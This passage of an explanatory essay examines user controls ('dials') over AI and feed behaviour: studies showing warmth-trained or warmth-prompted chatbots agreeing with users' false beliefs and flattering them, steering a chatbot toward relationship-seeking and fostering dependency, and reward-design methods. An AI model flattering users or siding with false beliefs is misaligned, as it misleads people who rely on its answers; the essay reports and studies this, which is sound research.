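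Both results could be right. Ten times as much training may do harm that a smaller amount does not, and the cold replies were also more direct and concise, which may have offset some of the damage. To find out, researchers would need to train one model separately on warm, neutral and cold versions of the same conversations, using both small and large amounts of data.

The objection is weaker for sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, their models sided with the user about 95% of the time before any training, so warmth could not have raised that rate much. Their later experiment, which used a smaller dataset matched to the test topics, contains some evidence against warmth. One of its tests checks whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers under pressure. Training in a warm tone for every topic lowered the honesty score on this test in all three models, from 0.50 to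 0.27 in one case. Training that used warmth only for emotional support, and a plainer tone elsewhere, gave better scores in all three, though the test has only 125 questions.

### Asking for warmth instead of training it

If ChatGPT's menus work by adding instructions to the prompt, the effect of telling a model to be warm matters more to ChatGPT's users than the effect of training it to be warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm, errors tended to rise, but by less and less consistently than after training. The increase still reached 14 points for one model when users stated a false belief.

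Shi and colleagues found that the same instruction could help one model and harm another. It cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. A small Llama model's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the long instruction also encouraged it to reason more carefully. But the Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. An instruction to be warm only when the user's message was emotional avoided most of GPT-4o mini's losses.

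Asking a model to play a more agreeable character can also make it more sycophantic than a less agreeable character would, but not necessarily more sycophantic than its default. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often with users' opinions. But in those nine models, the characters on average agreed less often than the model did with no character. One Llama model agreed 36% of the time by default and 5% when playing a character.

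All of these models are small or old, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors ChatGPT's warmth menu causes today. OpenAI could find out by asking ChatGPT the same questions at More, Default and Less, with and without a false belief in the message. Users notice a warmer tone in the first reply, but they can't easily check for errors themselves because they would need to know the right answers already.

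The side effect doesn't have to be permanent, either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from human writing, in which people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort. Training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might separate kindness from the reluctance to contradict, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

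A chatbot's style can also change the person who uses it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a Llama model tried to form a relationship with its user. They did this with a steering vector, the adjustable push on a model's internal activity described earlier. At high settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At low settings, it was formal and impersonal.

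The researchers first had 297 people rate the model at seven strengths, to check that users could perceive the differences and that the replies stayed coherent. For the main trials they kept five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 is the ordinary model. In one trial, 1,506 British adults had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The other trial recruited 2,028, and the 1,996 who started talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people a strength and either emotional or political topics.

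The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) in the month-long trial with those who had the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, over the month | No clear difference |
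| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No clear difference |
| Social health after a month | No clear difference |

The friendlier versions lost most of their early advantage because people tired of them and warmed to the formal ones. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. But attachment grew. People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions, even though people felt less and less understood.

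23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder when the conversations ended, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The ratio was one in 11 when they compared friendly chatbots discussing emotional topics with formal ones discussing politics. These figures need some caution because the researchers sorted people by the direction of the two trends, so very small changes counted. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

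### Is the setting people like the one that serves them?

The most popular strength was +0.5. People found it more engaging than the formal versions or the most effusive one, and it also produced the most attachment. Someone who chose a setting after one conversation would probably choose a strength close to +0.5. They would get a chatbot they enjoyed a little more at first and missed more later, with no measurable gain in wellbeing. The friendlier versions lifted people's mood just after a conversation by an average of only 2.5 points out of 100, and the lift shrank over the month.

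The trial did not find that the popular setting harmed people's wellbeing, either. It cannot show how people would use a real dial, because Kirk and colleagues assigned the strengths and participants could not change them. A user who tired of the jokes after two weeks might turn them down, while one who had grown attached might turn them up.

The steering vector also raised sycophancy. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers increased the vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than the trials used. Adding warmth through steering can therefore make a model more agreeable, as adding it through training or instructions can.

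### Which self sets the dial?

People often do things in the moment that they would not have planned. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loved the chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

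Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app and gets a value of v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of what the person could be doing instead. The impulsive self complicates this. With probability p, a post is tempting enough that the person moves on to the next one without deciding to. For someone who opens the app, the averages are:

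posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the posts the considered self wanted, and the second covers posts the person saw only because impulse kept them scrolling. Suppose v is 1.4, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Chance that a post is tempting (p) | Posts seen per visit | Benefit to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
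| 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the person worse off, so they stop opening the app. A company that counts posts and assumes more is better will raise p to 2/3, the point at which its users gain nothing. It can do this with good intentions, because better posts also lengthen visits and the count doesn't show the difference. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a browser plug-in working for the user would make the same mistake if it learned only from what the user did.

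A dial could supply the missing information if the considered self sets it. The model has no dials, but extending it suggests that which self sets a dial depends on where the control is. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and opening a settings menu before looking at the feed is a similar decision. But a user who presses "Show more" under a video halfway through an evening of scrolling does so when impulse is strongest. The same person could ask for less celebrity gossip in the menu at noon and for more of it with the button at midnight, and a system that treated the two requests alike would follow whichever came last.

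A settings menu only partly guards against impulse, since a person can also reopen it at midnight. Careful thought also doesn't solve the forecasting problem that the chatbot trial revealed. Someone can calmly choose the friendlier version after one conversation because they don't foresee that they will tire of it.

### A considered choice can still affect other people

The best evidence on how a feed changes when users' stated wishes replace their clicks comes from Twitter. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of ten tweets for each of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set was the top of Twitter's feed, ranked by predicted engagement, and the other was the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from,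 and said whether they wanted more like it.

Twitter's ranking showed people more anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than a feed of the latest tweets did. It also left them feeling worse about the other side. People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones. So clicks were a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least in politics.

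The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's version. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

Suppose a feed has four hostile posts, two attacking each party, and the reader rejects the two that attack their own. The feed now has half as many hostile posts, but all of them attack the other party. The reader may be happier with this feed, but the people it attacks had no part in the choice. They also lose a chance to reply, because the removed posts were theirs.

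The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and about half of them came from Twitter's engagement ranking. With a larger pool, people might have chosen polite posts from the other side. People's feelings about either side also did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and Twitter's. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. Whether ranking by stated wishes increases or reduces people's exposure to their own group may also depend on the groups concerned. Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook it reduced people's exposure to their own race or religion.

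Milli and colleagues removed much of the problem with a small change to how their simulation broke ties. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent about each tweet, so many tweets tied, and the simulation had ordered these at random. When it instead favoured tied tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side than before. The change never ranked a tweet above one the reader wanted more. Finer ratings would produce fewer ties, so protecting other people would more often mean overruling the user.

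Chatbot settings can also affect people other than the user. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships but more trusting of the AI. Someone who turns up agreeableness after a quarrel may be pleased with the advice and not apologize to the other person. The user's satisfaction would not reflect this harm, and might even increase with it.

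### Comparing dials with fixed defaults

A fixed default has side effects too, so removing the dials would not remove these effects. The hostile feed in the Twitter study was the default. The ChatGPT update that flattered people in April 2025 went to everyone, whether they wanted it or not. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that the median one released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their Llama model at a strength of +0.28. That is over halfway from the ordinary model to the strength that produced the most attachment.

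Developers also tend to choose defaults using ratings of short, single conversations, where the friendlier versions in the trial looked best. A company can therefore make the same mistake for all its users that one user makes by setting a dial on the first day.

Whether a dial helps depends on what the company would offer without it. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 errors per 100 answers in a neutral style and 17 in a warm one, roughly the average gap in the Oxford study. If 30% of users choose the warm style, the overall rate is 12.1 errors per 100 answers. That is lower than the 17 if warm were the default for everyone, but higher than the 10 if neutral were. If the people who choose warmth are often sad when they write, and their error rate is 22, the overall rate rises to 13.6. All of the additional errors would affect that group, so a fair comparison has to report its results separately as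 well as the average.

A study would also have to compare a dial with the best fixed default the company could build, since that default would have side effects too. Researchers could randomly give some people that default alone and others the same default with a dial, then follow everyone for several months, including those who never touch the dial. They would need to measure errors, attachment and wellbeing as well as satisfaction.

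Comparing users who have a dial with users who don't can miss the dial's effects on other people. If half the users of a social network get a dial and use it to filter out their opponents, writers may change what they post, and the other half will see those posts too. The two groups could then look alike even though the dial had changed the whole network. To detect that change, researchers would have to give the dial to some entire communities and withhold it from others.

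## Does a dial move responsibility from the company to the user?

Suppose a user sets a chatbot to be warmer, and it then agrees with the user's false belief about a medicine. The company can say that the user chose the setting, but the company decided what "warmer" would do, could have tested whether warmer answers contained more errors, and chose whether to warn anyone. Critics of user control worry that people will give more weight to the record of who changed the setting than to the company's role.

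Companies already point to users' behaviour without dials. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that ChatGPT's small notice to check important information shifts the work of checking onto users. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company argued in November 2025 that he had misused the product. If users had dials, a company could also cite the settings they chose. Privacy settings are a closer precedent, because companies have long treated them as a record of what users agreed to.

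### What privacy settings have shown

Privacy law mostly gives people rights to decide what happens to their data, an approach Solove (2012) calls privacy self-management in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. Once people consent, the law treats nearly any collection or use of their data as legitimate. Solove thinks people need these choices, but he also thinks the law relies on them too heavily, partly for reasons that would remain even if people were better informed.

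One reason is the number of decisions. Someone who uses 30 services with six dials each has 180 settings to consider, and an update can change what any of them does. Choices that each look harmless can also cause harm in combination. Solove makes this point about scattered pieces of data that companies put together, but it applies to settings too. A user might turn down caveats to save time and turn up confidence to get clearer advice, and end up with a chatbot that never indicates which answers are uncertain.

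Solove also argues that people can't weigh the harms of sharing data without knowing how others will use it later. Someone who gives out a phone number, for example, may not learn for years who has it. This argument applies less to most style dials, because a user who asks for fewer emojis sees the result at once. It applies more to a warmth dial, because warmth can come with extra errors that users can't easily notice.

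A setting is also weak evidence that its user accepted a risk. Many people say they care about privacy and then give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses an online field experiment to trace this behaviour to uncertainty about the risks. People who leave a risky setting on may be unable to tell how large the risk is.

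### When more control leads to more risk

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, found that control over personal information can lead people to reveal more of it. In their first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that every profile would appear online, and the other that a random half would. The second group had less control over publication and answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group, even though their profiles were less likely to appear.

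The results suggest that the second group were protecting themselves, though they may instead have seen less point in answering. They wrote about as much as the first group in reply to open questions, and the gap between the groups was wider for intrusive questions than for harmless ones.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the site. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff and other students could read the profiles than if only other students could, but the larger audience made much less difference when publication was certain. Feeling in control of publication seems to have distracted students from who would read their profiles.

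In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. The researchers said they planned to publish the anonymous answers and varied how students gave permission.

| How students gave permission | Share of answers they gave and agreed to publish, compared with the first group |
|---|---|
| By answering a question | – |
| One box covering all their answers | +25 percentage points |
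| A separate box for each answer | +36 percentage points |
| One box for all their answers, plus boxes for gender, age and country of birth | +24 percentage points |

Students in the first group could keep anything private by leaving the question blank, so the boxes mainly made their control more visible. Everyone who had a single box for their answers ticked it. Everyone in the last group also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, details that make a person much easier to identify.

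Brandimarte and colleagues argue that the students responded to the wrong thing. The students controlled whether to release an answer but not what other people would do with it, and the second matters more for their privacy. The researchers do not claim that the students revealed too much, since there is no objective standard for that.

A similar effect could cancel out the benefit of an AI dial. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 errors per 100 answers and its user catches half of them, leaving 5. The user turns up an "accuracy" dial, which cuts the errors to 8. But the user then trusts the chatbot more and catches only 30% of the errors, leaving 5.6, slightly more than before.

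In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. This is compatible with the results of the privacy experiments, because Klusowski and colleagues studied choices that gave people no real control, while the students in the privacy experiments had real control over one step and paid too little attention to the next. A dial that works but does less than its user assumes is closer to the students' situation.

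### Who gets the blame when something goes wrong?

People may also blame users for more than their settings caused. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this has happened to the operators of automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

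At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full during the accident, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, but early news coverage focused on human error.

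Misleading information also contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again, which made the correction seem like a mistake. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that kind because of icing, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

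Dials can mislead their users in a similar way. The "warmth" dial described earlier, for example, mostly rewarded length. Users may then blame themselves, as people with random feed settings often did. Elish points out that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver did not brake in time. Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

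Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became public. Elish's cases are selected examples, and they concern whom the public blamed, not who was legally liable. But they suggest that a dial's user will be treated more fairly if someone outside the company can examine what the setting did.

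### Do people blame users more for customising an AI?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They then rated how much blame the user and the AI each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
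|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Someone who turns up "profit" on an investment agent is most like the user in the second row, who sets an aim but not a method. Participants gave that user a fair amount of blame even though the request was harmless. The higher figure in the first row doesn't isolate the effect of control, because that user also asked for a crime.

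In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. When the developer had skipped security tests and the user had only asked for money, participants judged the user less harshly than when the story left out the developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Accounts of an accident that mention only the user and the machine may therefore make the user seem more responsible.

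Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues came closer to testing customisation in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. They asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional blogger who published a post after only skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin used either a standard language model or one trained further on Robin's own writing, and the post turned out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. The table shows how much the personalised model changed people's ratings of Robin on a 100-point scale.

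| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14 | +2 |
| United States | +18 | −3 |
| Singapore | +18 | +4 |
| China | +5 | +5 |

Personalising the model clearly raised Robin's credit everywhere except China, but had little effect on blame. In China, the difference in blame was statistically significant at first, but not after the researchers accounted for people's experience of AI and attitudes to technology. These results are mild evidence against the fear that customising an AI will make its user a scapegoat. But training a model on one's own writing differs from choosing a setting. Robin was also careless in every version, and people may have blamed Robin for that regardless of the software. A better test would describe the same harmful answer to different groups and vary only whether it came from the default or from a setting the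 user had chosen.

Dials can also help users avoid feeling responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people reported die rolls and could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes two groups who had to delegate the reporting to a machine. In one, people had to specify the number the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% were honest. The other group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". With this kind of goal-setting, only 12–16% were honest, according to Disabled World.

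The designers gave people a dial they could turn towards profit, which let them ask for dishonesty without telling the machine to lie. The people who turned it were still responsible for wanting the money. But a vague label can make it harder to hold either the user or the company responsible, because the user can say they never asked for lies and the company can say it only did what the user wanted.

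### An ethics dial for self-driving cars

Moving responsibility to the user can even be the purpose of a dial. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a self-driving car with a control that determines whose safety comes first when a crash is unavoidable. The passenger can favour other people, treat everyone equally or favour the people in the car. A more precise version lets the passenger set the two weights, which add up to 1:

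expected harm = weight on the person at risk × chance that the person dies

Suppose a passenger puts a weight of 0.6 on their own life and 0.4 on a pedestrian's, and the car takes the option with less expected harm. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, so its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, so its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the expected harm of driving on would be 0.28, and the car would drive on. With equal weights, the car would still swerve at that lower risk.

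Extreme settings have much worse results. With a weight of 0.95 on the passenger's life and 0.05 on a pedestrian's, the car would choose certain death for the pedestrian over a 10% risk of death for the passenger, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1.

The legal argument for the knob depends on who makes the choice. A driver who saves their own life at someone else's expense can often plead necessity. A programmer who decides in advance who will die is in no danger and may not have that defence. The knob gives the choice to the passenger, who may be able to plead necessity. Contissa and colleagues say this would give users responsibility for fundamental ethical choices and could make the cars easier to bring to market.

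They would still hold the manufacturer liable, along with the passenger, if the knob allows an illegal setting. Even a passenger with a defence against criminal charges might have to pay compensation, and a selfish setting should raise the cost of insurance. Legislators or courts would have to decide how selfish a setting can be.

Millar, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, also thinks designers should leave such choices to users. But in 2015 surveys by Bonnefon and others, people approved of cars that minimise deaths, yet preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would therefore leave everyone less safe, and that society should adopt one mandatory setting.

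The table illustrates their argument with invented numbers for two owners whose cars may meet on the road. Each number is a risk of death, in arbitrary units.

| | The other car minimises total harm | The other car protects its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises total harm | You: 1, the other owner: 1 | You: 2.5, the other owner: 0.5 |
| Your car protects you | You: 0.5, the other owner: 2.5 | You: 2, the other owner: 2 |

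Switching your car from minimising harm to protecting you cuts your risk from 1 to 0.5 if the other car minimises harm, and from 2.5 to 2 if it protects its owner. You are safer protecting yourself either way, and so is the other owner. But if you both do it, each of you has a risk of 2 instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off. Better information would not help, because neither owner has misunderstood the setting.

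The dilemma weakens if owners care about each other. In this example, protecting yourself always lowers your own risk by 0.5 and raises the other owner's by 1.5, so anyone who gives a stranger's risk more than a third of the weight they give their own would choose to minimise harm. Krügel reports a representative survey in Germany in which people were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. But a considerate owner who meets a selfish one still faces the highest risk in the table. A mandatory setting would protect considerate owners from this.

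*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory ethics settings. But Krügel's survey report points out that self-driving cars distribute risk even in ordinary traffic, and that a simple rule such as braking does not avoid this. Even if nothing in the car is called an ethics setting, leaving more room for a cyclist moves it closer to oncoming traffic.

### Which AI dials create the same problem?

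A dial creates this dilemma when any user can benefit by turning it up, but doing so harms other users more than it helps that user.

| Dial | Does it create the dilemma? |
|---|---|
| Novelty in a film list | No, because other people bear little of the cost |
| How hard a shopping or sales agent bargains | Yes, if tough agents win better terms but often fail to reach a deal with each other |
| How many attacks on the user's own side a feed shows | Possibly, if both sides filter them out and grow more hostile |
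| The speed of a self-driving car, as it affects pedestrians | No, because pedestrians have no dial, but they still bear a cost they did not choose |

For the film list, we only need to ask whether the user understood the setting. In the other cases, the user's consent isn't enough, because the setting can harm people who haven't consented. Bargaining agents may need a limit that applies to everyone, since a user who holds back alone will get worse deals. Cars need a speed limit to protect pedestrians, even if every passenger understands the dial.

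### Where law and company policy place responsibility

European law gives users some control over recommender systems without shifting responsibility to them. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors that decide what their recommender systems show, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. A platform that offers several options must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Other articles require the same platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, whatever options they give users.

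In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta over one of these controls, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but the apps did not keep users on it after they chose it. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the choice.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It thought TikTok's screen-time tools did too little to reduce the risk, partly because users could easily dismiss them. On that reasoning, offering a control doesn't meet a company's duty unless the control works.

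AI companies also limit what users can adjust. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. In the versions published in late 2025, neither users nor developers who build products on the models can override OpenAI's top-level rules. Developers can set further limits, and users can adjust what remains, including much of the tone and style.

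Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly lets users adjust some behaviour within limits. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Under the constitution, Claude should be more careful about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to be more cautious. These limits work like a restricted range on the ethical knob. Because the company sets the range, it is harder for the company to say that everything within it was the user's decision.

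Recent lawsuits by American states against OpenAI concern how the company designed and described ChatGPT, not settings that users chose, so they may not show how a court would treat a user's choice of "More" warmth. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different age groups.

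### Withholding control is also a choice

A company that offers no dials still decides for everyone how warm, blunt or cautious its system will be. Solove recognises the same difficulty in privacy law, where consent is often not meaningful but paternalistic rules deny people a choice even more directly. Removing dials would make it clearer who is responsible, but it would leave some users with a system that suits them badly.

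A company can let users set a dial and still be responsible for effects that only the company can know about. A user who asks for harsh feedback on a short story can foresee that it might hurt, and can change the setting if it does. But if a warmth setting makes medical answers less accurate, the company can find that out far more easily than the user.

Solove's later article *Murky Consent* suggests a way to reflect this difference. In the abstract, reproduced by PogoWasRight, Solove argues that doubtful consent should give a company only a weak and very restricted licence to use people's data, with firm limits on harmful uses. For dials, a user who chose "More" warmth would be agreeing to a change in the chatbot's tone, but not to more medical errors, or to the company inferring that they are lonely and using that to advertise to them.

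## Which designs help people set dials well?

Dials are hard to set largely because users have to guess what a number will do. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the guesswork, often with small groups of specialists. Many of these methods let people respond to examples instead of choosing numbers unaided.

### Scoring a setting

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, such as a drive. The person looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and software checks whether the better one also earns more reward in total. Leaving ties aside:

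score = (pairs the reward ranks as the person did − pairs it ranks the other way) / all pairs

The score is 1 if the reward agrees with the person on every pair, 0 if it agrees on half of them, and −1 if it agrees on none.

Suppose a chatbot's reward is accuracy + w × warmth, and a user has compared four pairs of answers.

| Pair | The answer the user preferred | The reward agrees if w is |
|---|---|---|
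| 1 | More accurate by 0.2, less warm by 0.3 | below 0.67 |
| 2 | Less accurate by 0.1, warmer by 0.5 | above 0.2 |
| 3 | More accurate by 0.3, less warm by 0.2 | below 1.5 |
| 4 | Less accurate by 0.2, warmer by 0.4 | above 0.5 |

At a weight of 0.3, the reward matches the user's preference on the first three pairs but not the fourth, so the score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. At 0.6 it matches on all four and the score is 1. At 1 it gets the first pair wrong and the score falls to 0.5. The user could move the slider until the score peaks, without knowing the scale behind it. Every weight between 0.5 and 0.67 gets a perfect score, so choosing among those would take more pairs.

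The score compares total reward over a whole run, so it can reveal the mistake specialists made in the gridworld study, which was to judge each moment separately. It also needs no training, so it can update as soon as a weight changes.

A reward can score fairly high and still contain a serious error. In a driving example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving that crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather leave the car parked. That pair matters most for safety, but the reward still scores 0.67 because its ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six possible pairs.

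The same paper tested the score on 11 practitioners, who chose between ready-made reward functions for the gridworld's food-and-water task. They picked the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the two functions and 93% when they also saw the scores. Adding a plot of where the rankings differed raised this to 95%. But the researchers gave them a ranking of 12 trajectories, based on the task's own measure of success. Outside an experiment, someone would have to produce that ranking, and the comparison did not count the time this takes.

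Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. They watched pairs of clips to learn what an expert preferred, and could see how much reward each clip would earn under their current weights. Six also saw the score. Software trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for software trained on the other five's.

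With groups this small, one person can change the result. The spread of results in the group without the score implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person had succeeded, that group's average would have doubled to about 40%. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. In both studies, participants had to match somebody else's preferences, so the results show that the score can help specialists turn a known preference into weights, but not whether it helps people work out what they want.

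### Letting software find the weights

Once a person has compared pairs of results, software can choose the weights itself. In the chatbot example, it could pick a value between 0.5 and 0.67, and the user would never touch a slider. The usual method assumes that people tend to prefer whichever option has the higher total:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(total for A − total for B))

If A's total is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The software adjusts the weights to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible.

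Muslimani and colleagues propose training on a smoothed version of their score instead. Each pair can then change the score by at most 1, which limits the damage from a mistaken comparison. Their method matched or beat the usual one in three simulated control tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it better captured distinct driving styles.

Learning weights from comparisons spares people from choosing numbers, but it can take many comparisons. The expert in the landing study judged 148 pairs, far more than most chatbot users would. Cash and Oppenheimer's simulations showed that a dozen or so choices give only a rough estimate of one person's weights. People also can't correct weights they never see. A company could use a few comparisons to set the starting position of a visible dial, which the user could then change.

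### Treating a setting as evidence

A setting that works in familiar situations may be wrong in new ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later comes to lava, which the engineer never considered, and drives into it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the engineer's choice of reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

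Inverse reward design treats the weights a person sets as a clue to the weights they really want:

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated weights produce)

The formula applies to the situations the person had in mind, and β is how good the system assumes they are at setting weights. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights.

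Suppose the user of the travel-booking program described earlier chose to favour cheap fares after trying it only on weekend trips with direct flights. For a long journey, the program finds a £500 fare with three connections and a £600 direct flight. If it takes the setting literally, it ignores connections and books the £500 fare. But the weekend trips don't show how much the user minds changing planes. If avoiding each connection could plausibly be worth anything from £0 to £100 to the user, the £500 fare is equivalent to a direct flight costing £500 to £800. A cautious program would compare the worst cases, £800 and £600, and book the direct flight.

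Someone who doesn't mind connections would then pay £100 too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect follow-up questions to work better. The travel program could ask how much the user would pay to avoid a connection. Trade-off questions like this gave better weights in Fischer's experiments.

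In simulations, robots that treated the reward as evidence avoided lava much more reliably than robots that followed it literally. The study had no human participants. Its method also assumes that people's errors are random, but many of the errors described earlier, such as failing to adjust for range, are systematic. A system that treats a systematic error as a preference could assign high confidence to the wrong weights.

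### Setting a dial one situation at a time

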